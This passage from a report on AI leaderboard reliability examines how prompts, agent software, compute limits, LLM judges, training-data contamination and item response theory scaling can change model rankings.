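| XSTest | 48 | 29.2% | 36.1% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 25.0% | – | 3 |

On XSTest, someone could get any of the six orders by choosing the setup. Part of the instability on TruthfulQA and BBQ comes from mixing two scoring methods, which arguably measure different things. When Li and colleagues scored TruthfulQA only by probability, all 12 setups gave the same order. But reversals remained on all four other benchmarks regardless of the scoring method.

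The study has several limits, most of which its authors state. It covers three small open-weight models of similar size, which the researchers compressed to run on consumer hardware. It uses one fixed set of about 300 items per benchmark, and the setups were hand-picked rather than sampled from what testers really do. The sixth order on XSTest appears only when the answers are most random. A flip counts the same whether the models are a tenth of a point or ten points apart. The results are therefore good evidence that reasonable choices can reverse close safety comparisons, but they do not estimate how often this happens on leaderboards with a wider range of models.

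Li and colleagues also ran one model through three popular evaluation packages under nominally the same settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. As in the 2023 dispute, the packages scored different things under the same benchmark name. Each package drew its own 300 examples, so the choice of items may account for a small part of these gaps.

Newer models may be less sensitive to wording on simple tests. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but differences of that size weren't statistically significant with so few questions. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn text into numerical representations, and gave each in turn its best prompt while its rivals got their worst. Every model could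 then reach or approach first place. A fair test wouldn't assign prompts this way, so the result is an upper limit on the effect. Much of the movement came from the rivals' prompts.

### Agent software and computing limits

In agent tests, the software around the model supplies its prompts and tools. Epoch AI considers the choice of this software the most influential one in setting up such a test. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the software changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Using the same software for every model may suit some models better than others. Testing each model in its developer's own product may show more of what the model can do, but makes it hard to separate the model's effect on the score from the software's.

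Scores also depend on how the tester reaches the model. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between its own interface and a standard one. Epoch AI also ran several open models through different hosting companies. Some companies cut answers short or returned errors, and one did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so all three effort levels scored the same. The companies served GLM-4.6, a newer model, noticeably worse than an established one. These faults can change the order because they lower new models' scores just when a leaderboard first lists them.

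Memory and time limits are less visible. Terminal-Bench 2.0's creators recommend an amount of memory and processing power for each task. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the benchmark under six settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict one.

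Extra resources mainly prevented crashes, up to about three times the recommended amount. Errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose faster than errors fell because agents could use approaches that need more memory. On one statistics task, some models began by installing large software packages and ran out of memory under strict limits, while others wrote the calculation themselves with the standard tools. A stricter limit therefore favours models that use fewer resources over those that use more.

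Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the setups are known to match. It tested the effect across several Claude models and found the same direction each time, but did not rigorously test other companies' models. The experiment shows that scores change, and the statistics task example makes it plausible that the order does too, but Anthropic does not report how often the order changes.

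Terminal-Bench 4.0, the version used in the Artificial Analysis index, has time limits set with Anthropic's method. Agents get eight hours for every task, and leading models now rarely run out of time. Time limits can affect the order because models work at very different speeds. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (pieces of text) in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and still sometimes reached the limit.

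Repairing a test can raise scores a lot without changing the order much. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports that 28 of the 89 tasks were repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.958. Like tau, this measure is 1 for identical orders and can stay high when neighbours swap places.

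### Grading models

Many tests use a language model to judge answers. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, studied whether a judge gives the same verdict twice and whether a different judge would agree, using four judges and ten models. Each judge graded the same answers ten times at temperature 0.

The judges varied widely in consistency. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge compares answers with those of a reference model, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, changed 4.9%. Gemini's changes mostly cancelled out in the totals, and the set of models in the top three, the top five and so on was the same in all ten runs, though some neighbours in the middle of the ranking swapped places. With the two Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between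 runs.

Changing the judge had a larger effect. On Arena-Hard, the rankings from Gemini and the Sonnet judges put 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders (Kendall's tau of 0.42 to 0.64). Ayyagari also tested 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held in every run of the main judge, but only eight held with every judge that graded them. The size of the disagreement is less certain because a length limit cut off some answers before grading.

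Small changes to a judge's instructions can also affect scores. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), asking the judge for only a label lowered the total Arena-Hard score by 4.09 points. An unchanged second run moved the total by about a point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of prompts.

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis updated its index to version 4.1.1 and changed the grader on three tests. GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-4o on the exam questions of HLE, a Qwen3 model on the long-document test AA-LCR, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on AA-Omniscience. Most models' index scores changed by less than a point, and the same models stayed at the top. The largest change was a 2.7-point gain for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

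This result is more reassuring than Ayyagari's, probably because the graders had a simpler job. Checking a short answer against a known one depends less on the grader's preferences than choosing the better of two open-ended answers. The graded tests were also only part of the index. But Artificial Analysis published no tau for the old and new rankings, and it adopted the corrected version of τ³-Banking at the same time. A model that gains 2.7 points overtakes any model that was less than 2.7 points ahead and whose score did not change. The result is also weak evidence about AA-Briefcase, where judges compare whole pieces of work.

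### What a compiler must publish

Many disagreements between published scores are impossible to trace. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspected a difference in settings but could not identify it, because testers often don't report their prompts and temperatures.

What outsiders need depends on what they want to check.

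| Purpose | What the compiler has to publish |
|---|---|
| Repeat a run | Items, code, exact prompts, temperature, length limits, number of runs, model version, reasoning effort and hosting company |
| Repeat an agent test | All of the above, plus the version of the agent software, the tools, the time limit and the computing resources |
| Check the grading | The models' answers, the answer key, the extraction rules, and the grader's version and instructions |
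| Calculate the standard error of a lead | Each model's result on each item |
| Recalculate the ranking | Component scores, conversions, weights and the treatment of errors and missing results |

For agent tests, Anthropic recommends stating both the amount of memory guaranteed to each task and the higher amount at which the system stops the task.

Artificial Analysis lists the number of questions, the number of repeats, the type of scoring and the weight for each component of its index. That is enough to recalculate the composite approximately and to estimate unpaired standard errors for many components. A paired comparison also needs the results for each item. For private items, a compiler can publish these results under code numbers without showing the questions, but they give developers more feedback than a total score does. The compiler could instead calculate the paired standard errors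 and publish only those.

Version numbers can show which old results are still comparable. Terminal-Bench now changes the first number when testers must rerun the models, for example because of new tasks or different time limits. A change in the second number means regrading the stored attempts is enough, and a change in the third means the old results remain valid.

Even a fully documented ranking can become impossible to reproduce. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the older one disappeared from the platform during the study. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the run, and the grading can be checked only if the compiler has kept the model's answers.

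## Whether contamination changes the order or only raises scores

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Rerunning the test cannot detect it. Contamination usually raises scores, but it changes a ranking only if it raises some models' scores more than others'. Evidence that a test has leaked therefore doesn't by itself show that its ranking is wrong.

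### How test items reach training data

Language models learn mostly from text collected on the web. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an index of 46 terabytes of such text, searched it for items from 24 benchmarks and traced several matches to their origins. Some items originally came from the web, such as the contest problems in AIME 2024 and the software repairs in SWE-bench. Others spread after publication, when online quizzes and newer benchmarks reused GSM8K's arithmetic problems, and blogs and papers printed GPQA questions as examples.

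*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes a single educational website that contains much of MMLU's electrical engineering section, with answers and explanations. The site is part of DCLM, a web collection used to train the open model OLMo-2.

The filters developers use to select good text can make such leaks more common. Godey and colleagues hid 35 test items among almost 100,000 web documents and ranked them all with four quality filters. The filter used for OLMo-2's data placed every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. Keeping only that top 5% makes these items about 20 times as frequent in the remaining data. The filter learned to give high scores to text that looks like a question followed by a clear explanation, as a solved test item does. This may help explain why 24% of MMLU's questions appear word for word in OLMo-2's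 training data, compared with 1% for its predecessor.

If a developer has a model rewrite web pages or invent variations on mathematics problems, test items in the source material can also enter the training data in new words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pre-training text, including rewrites and worked solutions. A developer may also download a dataset that bundles a benchmark's test questions with its training questions, and train on both by mistake.

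### How researchers measure overlap

Xu and colleagues cut each question into strings of 50 characters, starting a new string at every word, and count how many of them appear in a body of text:

Overlap = strings found ÷ all strings

They call an item dirty if the overlap is at least 80%, suspicious if it is at least 20% but below 80%, and clean if it is lower. For example, a question that yields 30 strings is dirty if at least 24 of them are found. For reading tests they search for the passage instead of the question, and for large benchmarks they check a sample of 1,000 items.

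| Benchmark | The Pile (text to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Web crawl of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, reading comprehension | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| MMLU | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.9% | 16.2% | 7.1% |
| GSM8K | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| HLE | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DCLM-baseline has the highest rates for the older tests partly because it is a large selection from many years of crawls, while the last column covers a single crawl. The newer tests are clean in the older collections because those collections predate them. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so its 10% is three problems. In a composite that mixes old imported tests with recent ones, most of the leaked items are probably in the old tests.

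The result also depends on what counts as a match. Xu and colleagues found no contaminated items in HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the right continuation of a short text. Godey and colleagues searched OLMo-2's training data, which overlaps with DCLM, for the last sentence of each prompt followed by its correct ending. They found exact matches for 19% of the HellaSwag items from the how-to site WikiHow.

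### The condition for a changed order

Inflation is the number of points that leaked items add to a model's score on a component. Suppose that Model A leads Model B, and that the affected component has a share w of the composite's weight. Without the leak, B would lead if

w × (A's inflation − B's inflation) > A's lead

In the two-model example, A leads by 74.0 to 73.6 when the compiler pools all the items, and the imported items carry 60% of the weight. If contamination inflated A's score on those items by 0.67 points more than the other model's, that would account for the whole lead, because 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.4. On 600 imported questions, this difference amounts to four extra questions that A got right only because it remembered them.

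Contamination can overturn a larger lead only if it inflates one model's scores much more than the other's. In the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the components that are not private carry 40% of the weight. To gain one point on its rival overall, a model would need 2.5 points more inflation across all of these components. If only HLE-Diamond leaked, which has a 10% weight, the model would need 10 points more.

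Equal leaks can change the order too, which is less obvious. If a model's true accuracy is p and it has memorised a random share c of the items, its score is

Score = p + c(1 − p)

When two models memorise the same share, c, of a test's items, the weaker model gains more because it had more wrong answers to correct. The better model stays ahead on that test, but its lead shrinks by the fraction c. In a composite, that smaller lead may no longer make up for a deficit on another component.

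Suppose A's 90% and B's 84% on the imported items are their true accuracies, and both models then memorise a fifth of those items. A rises to 92% and B to 87.2%. With the in-house scores of 50% and 58% unchanged, B now leads the pooled ranking by 75.5 to 75.2. The order of these two models reverses whenever both memorise more than a ninth of the imported items. A compiler therefore cannot dismiss contamination on the grounds that every developer trains on the same web.

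### Why overlap is not inflation

A test item found in a web collection raises a model's score only if the model trained on it, remembered the answer and would otherwise have got it wrong. MMLU has a 27.7% overlap with DCLM-baseline. Perfect recall of the overlapping questions could add at most 2.8 points to the MMLU score of a model that would otherwise get 90% of them right, and at most 11.1 points to that of a model that would otherwise get 60% right.

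Some matches contain the question but not the answer. Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the dirty items. DCLM-baseline contained both the question and its correct answer, in the benchmark's format, for 82.6% of them. It contained only the question for another 10.9%, and about 1% were false matches, typically on very short questions. In the January 2025 crawl, the question-only share was 30.2%.

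Models may score differently on leaked and unleaked items partly because the two groups differ in difficulty, which makes it harder to measure inflation by comparing them. Godey and colleagues split MMLU according to whether each question appears in OLMo-2's training data and tested ten models on both parts. All ten scored higher on the leaked part. OLMo-2 and one of the Gaperon models, which had a different training mix, each scored 6.2 points higher. The questions that people copy onto websites may be easier, or the same facts may have appeared elsewhere in the models' training data. Godey and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations from memorisation with their data.

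The differences between models still allow a rough estimate of how much contamination could change their order. Excluding a model deliberately trained on the test, the advantage on leaked questions ranged from 3.8 points for Lucie-7B to 8.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. Even if contamination caused all of that advantage, the leaked 24% of MMLU would raise Llama's overall score by only 1.1 points more than Lucie's (0.24 × 4.6). In a composite that gives MMLU a weight of 10%, the difference would be about 0.1 points. This estimate covers only one test and the leaks that an exact search can find, but it suggests that accidental contamination mainly affects the order of nearly tied models.

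Evidence also suggests that leading models have seen public tests. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess it. The question doesn't reveal the exact wording of a wrong option, so a correct guess suggests memory. All three models guessed correctly much more often on three published tests than on newly generated questions. They sometimes guessed correctly on the new questions too, perhaps because the options followed a pattern. The experiment is good evidence that the models had seen the published tests, but it doesn't show whether this changed their ranking, because knowing a wrong option doesn't show how many points a model gained.

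### Experiments with deliberate leaks

Researchers can measure score inflation directly by training a model on test items. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) trained a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters to memorise 200 public science questions. They compared it with OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o mini on those questions and on 100 new ones that test the same ability.

| Model | Memorised public items | Fresh items |
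|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 0.625 | 0.53 |
| Small model after memorising | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.845 | 0.81 |

The small model ranks first on the public items and second on the fresh ones. It scored 26 points lower on the fresh items, but the untrained version also scored about 10 points lower on them, so Apartsin and Aperstein attribute the remaining 16 points to memorisation. Training also raised the model's score on the fresh items by 21 points, so some of what it learned carries over to new items.

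This shows that a leak can reverse the order of two models, but the conditions strongly favoured a reversal, because every item had leaked to one model and, as far as anyone knows, none had leaked to the other. The order on the fresh items is also uncertain, because a gap of 7 points on 100 questions has a standard error of about 6 points if the models' errors are unrelated.

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared training that included benchmark questions with training on clean data alone. They trained three versions of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The first was trained on 15,000 clean examples, the second on 1.2 million, and the third on 13,735 examples that combined 10,000 clean ones with three copies of six complete benchmarks. The GPQA Diamond scores below are derived from the published averages.

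| Test | 15,000 clean | Clean plus test items | 1.2 million clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 50.8 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 41.7 | 59.1 | 50.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.7 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 62.5 |
| Minerva Math | 34.0 | 44.5 | 37.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| Average | 42.5 | 53.3 | 61.2 |

The contaminated version averaged 53.3 and the small clean one 42.5, so contamination would move it past any uncontaminated model with an average between those scores. It beat the version with far more clean data only on GPQA Diamond and Minerva Math. The contaminated version would rank first overall only if those two tests had about two thirds of the weight.

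The effect of the same leak also varied widely between tests. Although the model had trained on both tests in full, the leak raised its score by about 18 points on AIME 2025 and not at all on AMC 2023. An outsider therefore could not have calculated the inflation just from knowing which tests had leaked.

Godey and colleagues trained contaminated models, called Garlic, by mixing test questions with ordinary text late in training and shuffling the answer options. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a mixture with 16% test material to match Qwen2-7B's average score, and even higher proportions did not produce perfect scores. They suggest that the ordinary text kept the model from memorising everything. When test material exceeded 75% of the mixture, the model mostly memorised, and its scores collapsed if the prompt's wording differed slightly from the training format. Re-implementing a benchmark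 with a different prompt can therefore reveal a heavy leak that a repeat run with the original prompt would miss.

The leak changed the model's rank by different amounts in the report's two evaluations. The next table compares the 8-billion-parameter model with the same six other models in each.

| Evaluation | Clean version | Contaminated version |
|---|---|---|
| No worked examples in the prompt | 5th of 7 (57.0) | 2nd of 7 (65.2) |
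| Five worked examples | 5th of 7 (67.1) | 4th of 7 (70.1) |

The two evaluations use partly different tests, so the worked examples may not explain all of the difference. On one French test in the second evaluation, the contaminated version scored 15 points lower than the clean one.

Model size also seems to matter. On MMLU with five worked examples, the clean versions with 8 and 24 billion parameters scored 52.0 and 52.2, while the contaminated versions scored 64.9 and 79.8, a gap of about 15 points. Larger models may memorise more from the same leak, which would help the models that usually lead anyway, but the report does not establish that both contaminated versions had the same share of test material in their training.

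Testing on fresh items does not always remove the advantage that contamination gives a model. Godey and colleagues tested the contaminated 8-billion-parameter models on four benchmarks they had kept out of the leak. On CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, the score rose from 39.4 to as much as 56.3, above EuroLLM-9B's 51.9. The model may have learned useful facts from the leaked exams, or it may just have become better at exam questions. Better exam technique would resemble the uneven preparation that equal training for all models is meant to remove.

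### Old items and fresh ones

Defenders of public tests argue that models may score lower on new items but mostly stay in the same order. The best-known early comparison is GSM1k, a 2024 set of new arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K. Apartsin and Aperstein cite it as evidence that models had memorised the older problems, but lower scores alone don't show whether the order changed. The order mostly stayed the same on the re-collected vision tests that Allouah and Duchi cite.

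HellaSwag offers a similar comparison for language models. Some of its items come from WikiHow articles, which crawlers can easily collect, and the rest come from captions of videos in the ActivityNet dataset. Godey and colleagues scored eight small models separately on each source.

| Model | ActivityNet items | WikiHow items | WikiHow items found in OLMo-2's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.2 | 77.7 | 79.6 |
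| OLMo-2-1B | 59.7 | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.3 | 67.3 | 67.8 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 53.3 | 62.3 | 64.0 |
| CroissantLLM | 50.7 | 54.9 | 55.8 |
| Gaperon-Garlic-1.5B | 51.2 | 54.8 | 56.6 |
| Gaperon-Pepper-1.5B | 49.2 | 53.8 | 56.4 |
| Gaperon-Young-1.5B | 48.8 | 53.8 | 55.9 |

The gaps between models differ a lot between the two sources, but the order hardly changes. Gemma leads the last model by 14 points on ActivityNet items and by 24 on WikiHow items. Of the 28 pairs of models, 26 are in the same order on both sources, one is tied on WikiHow, and one is reversed by a fraction of a point. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.89.

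This supports the reply, with two qualifications. The ActivityNet items are less likely to have copies on the web but are not new, and the stronger models may really be better at how-to texts. A stable order within one test also does not guarantee a stable order in the composite, because a model that leads by 24 points on that test can make up a larger deficit elsewhere than one that leads by 14. OLMo-2 gained more than the other models on items found in its own training data, scoring 4.3 points above its WikiHow average, but its score was too far from its neighbours' for this to change its rank.

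*CoEval* includes a smaller comparison in which GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B finished in that order on both public and newly generated questions. Their accuracies on the public science questions were 97%, 94% and 83%, and a panel of judges scored them 0.77, 0.68 and 0.50 on the new questions about drug interactions. Models this far apart are easy to rank, though, and the two sets differ in subject and scoring. Apartsin and Aperstein also found that three different models came first across four new subjects, so a changed order on fresh items may reflect the subject rather than contamination.

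A stricter comparison would run the same models on old items and on new ones with the same subjects, format and difficulty. It would also need a baseline, because even two random halves of an old test will not rank models with similar scores identically. Only disagreement beyond that level would suggest contamination. None of the comparisons above meets these conditions for the leading models of 2026. They make it plausible that large gaps between models persist on new items, but provide little evidence about the order at the top.

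New items also have faults. Islam and colleagues generated 1,854 questions from textbooks for $515, and an expert who checked 100 of the machine learning questions found three wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them, and both models then took the test. If models do better on questions written in their own style, new items could remove the unfair advantage from contamination but introduce a different one.

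### What removal involves and misses

Developers can search their training data for test items and delete the matches. Wang and colleagues removed from their clean data any example that shared 13 consecutive words or tokens with the tests. Exact searches like this miss paraphrases and translations. Xu and colleagues note that theirs can miss copies with even small differences in text, and Godey and colleagues found web copies of MMLU questions that their search had missed because of formatting. A looser search catches more copies but also deletes unrelated text, especially when the question is short.

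Current training methods make leaked test items harder to find. *K2-Horizon* describes removing benchmark items as a separate step in preparing pre-training data. Its largest model is then trained on about 1.9 trillion more tokens, and finally with reinforcement learning and worked demonstrations. A test item could enter at any of these stages, and text matching could miss a rewritten problem because it may share no long string with the original. The K2 Team has published 21.6 terabytes of training data and the code that produced it, so outsiders can search for any test items that remain. Four of the six models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, so a leak in that text would have reached all four, though models of different sizes may not have memorised it equally well.

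Most leading developers do not publish their training data. Testing the finished model for contamination is a poor substitute for inspecting that data, because detection methods can fail.

When only some developers remove leaked test items from their training data, a ranking can become less fair, because those developers give up points that others keep. Godey and colleagues decided not to clean their data because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers had not cleaned theirs thoroughly. They argue that the rewards for a high score encourage contamination even if nobody intends to cheat.

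A compiler can also drop leaked items and recalculate the ranking, but this may change the order even if the leak helped neither model. Suppose the compiler in the two-model example finds 100 leaked items among the 600 imported ones, and neither model gained from them. On those 100 items, A has 90 correct and B has 84, in line with their usual rates. Without them, A has 650 correct answers and B has 652, so B takes the lead. The order changes because imported items now make up 56% of the pool instead of 60%. The compiler can avoid this by scoring each source separately and keeping the weights at 60% and 40%. A then leads by 74.0 to 73.6, as before.

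## Whether items of different difficulty can be put on one scale

Scoring each source separately keeps the weights fixed when a compiler drops items, but it doesn't show how a percentage on one source compares with a percentage on another. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined cases from five public datasets to test how well 12 models judge the urgency of a medical problem. Llama 3.3 70B, which finished last, got 68.0% of the HealthBench cases right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which finished second, got 68.3% of the cases from a Reddit forum right. The two percentages are almost equal because the Reddit cases were harder. The 12 models averaged 61.1% on them and 79.4% on the HealthBench cases.

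Differences in difficulty matter less when every model takes every test, because a hard test then lowers every model's average. But many models are missing some results, and averaging only the tests a model took gives it a higher score if it skipped a hard one.

### Capability and difficulty

Item response theory (IRT), which estimates abilities and difficulties together, comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams and examiners want comparable marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, applies the idea to whole benchmarks with this formula:

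Expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when x is 0. A model should therefore score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point.

Suppose that two tests both have a slope of 1, and that their difficulties are 0 and 2.

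| Capability of the model | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 2) | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 84% |

A model of capability 2 averages 69% if it takes both tests and 88% if it takes only the easy one. It would rank above a model of capability 3 that took both, just by skipping the hard test. A model that takes both needs a capability of about 3.4 to average 88%.

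The table also shows that a percentage point does not always represent the same gain in capability. When capability rises from 2 to 3, the score rises by 7 points on the easy test and 23 on the hard one, so more than three quarters of the increase in a plain average comes from the hard test.

Real test sets differ in how hard their items are and in how much that difficulty varies. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which introduces a shared format for evaluation results, fits one IRT scale to items from several sources. On that scale, the items of Wordle Arena, a word-puzzle test, were generally harder than those of GPQA Diamond and varied more in difficulty.

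Tests also differ in slope. Epoch AI gives the programming test WeirdML and the visual-puzzle test ARC-AGI the same difficulty on its index, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that difficulty more sharply, while WeirdML separates models over a wider range. Scores barely change with capability when a model is far above or below a test's difficulty, so a saturated test has little influence on a strong model's estimated capability.

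### How shared models link two tests

Models that took more than one test make it possible to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, which are all unknown at the start. Suppose Model P scored 88% on an easy test and 50% on a hard one. If both slopes are 1, the hard test must be 2 units harder. Model Q took only the easy test and scored 88%, while Model R took only the hard test and scored 62%. Q has the higher percentage, but R has the higher capability on the common scale, at 2.5 compared with 2 for Q.

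When the same takers sit two tests, their results can be used to put the items from both on one scale. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, call this common-person linking. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) argues that it suits language models particularly well. Every model in that study answered every item, so all the models served as links. When two groups of models take different tests, items shared by both tests can link them instead.

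The accuracy of a link depends on the models that form it. If Model P had been prepared for the easy test and would otherwise have scored 73% there, the true gap in difficulty is 1 unit. R's capability is then 1.5, which puts it below Q. P's preparation has therefore changed the order of Q and R, which never took the same test.

The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero point or unit, so somebody has to choose them, though the choice cannot affect the order. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions the same, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar scale, on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. A model that solves a task half the time is therefore 200 points below one that solves it three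 quarters of the time. CAISI (2026) used this scale to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models.

### From least squares to ranges of plausible values

Ho, Denain and colleagues introduced the method behind the Epoch index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts these values to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. To fix the scale, they gave the language test WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They left out models with three or fewer benchmark results because these link the tests poorly.

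The current index uses a Bayesian version of the same formula, which produces a range of plausible values for each unknown instead of a single best one. Each benchmark has its own noise level, and the noise is greatest for expected scores near 50%:

Standard deviation = 2 × noise level × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

Epoch AI reports the average of a model's plausible values and a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty because the scale is defined by them, so every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two. A reader comparing two neighbours in the ranking needs the probability that one is ahead of the other, which the same calculation could provide by counting how often each scores higher across the plausible values.

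Because the fit uses all the data at once, new results can change old estimates. Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift slightly even if its own scores have not changed. To reproduce the index as it stood on a given date, an outsider therefore needs every score used on that date, including scores for models they are not interested in.

### How well one number predicts the scores

Ho and colleagues tested their method in several ways. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain.

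| Check or change | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicted against actual scores, benchmarks with more than 25 results | Average R² of 0.71 |
| The same, benchmarks with more than 40 results | Average R² of 0.81 |
| A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% in place of the S-shaped curve | Almost the same fit |
| A different benchmark to fix the scale | Very small changes in capability |
| Looser rule on how many results a model needs | Similar capabilities, more outliers |
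| Random benchmarks left out, 100 times | Leading models improve by 0.43 to 0.64 units a year, against 0.55 with all benchmarks |

They also compared the capabilities with the time horizon, an outside measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. Capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. The median R² among 18 single benchmarks with enough shared models was 0.62.

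This is good evidence that the scale captures something general and can track progress over several years, but much weaker evidence about the order of close competitors. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, and o3 and Grok 4 both scored 2.51. The test that left out random benchmarks checked the speed of progress, which can stay steady while neighbouring models change places.

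Epoch AI produced some of the data by running benchmarks itself under consistent conditions and took the rest from outside testers, who often used different agent software for different models. Where a model had several scores on one benchmark, Ho and colleagues kept the highest, which favours models that people have tested in more ways.

A check for gaming compared capability estimates from benchmarks that leading companies have publicly reported with estimates from benchmarks they have not. Estimates from the reported group were 0.12 units higher on average, equal to two or three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. The average would also not show gaming that helps only some models.

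### What the slopes do to the two-model example

Ho and colleagues point out that if someone splits one benchmark into two similar halves, a fit based on whole benchmarks treats them as two benchmarks and counts the material roughly twice. How the compiler divides the items into test sets therefore still affects the result, as it did under plain averaging, when splitting the imported items into two sets gave Model A the lead.

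Fitting individual items avoids this problem but gives the slopes a large role. In the standard two-parameter model, a model's estimated capability rises with the sum of the slopes of the items it got right. If all imported items in the two-model example have a slope of 1 and all in-house items a slope of s, the sums for Models A and B are

A: 540 + 200s

B: 504 + 232s

With equal slopes, this is the same as pooling, and A leads. The sums are equal when s is 1.125, and B leads when s is higher, meaning that the in-house items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. Difficulty has no effect on this order because both models answered the same items. IRT corrects for difficulty only when models answered different items.

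*Position* (2025), a paper on what evaluators mean by capability, also notes that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different slopes. Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose. A user who wants to know how many tasks a model will complete needs its accuracy, but a researcher who believes in an underlying ability has reason to trust the steeper items more.

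The fit now sets these weights instead of the compiler. It estimates them from the other models in the data, so a different pool of models can produce different weights. The estimates may also be poor. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the usual IRT software was built for human tests. AI benchmarks typically have fewer test takers and far more items, and the models' abilities may form clusters instead of a smooth bell curve.

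### Missing results

IRT works well when a model was not run on a test because the test was hard or new. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) compares IRT with plain averaging on data with missing results and large differences in difficulty, and finds that IRT recovers the true order of the models better. But most of its experiments use results simulated with an IRT model, which, as the paper acknowledges, favours methods that take difficulty into account. The simulations show that averaging can produce a badly wrong order, but not how much better IRT does on real results.

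Gaps that depend on the score itself are a harder problem. Suppose a model of capability 2 takes two tests of difficulty 2 and, because its skills are uneven, scores 62% on one and 38% on the other. If its developer publishes both scores, the fit puts the model at 2. If the developer publishes only the better one, the fit puts the model at 2.5, and nothing in the data shows that a lower score is missing. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose which scores to report. To limit the effect, it runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish low scores as well as high ones.

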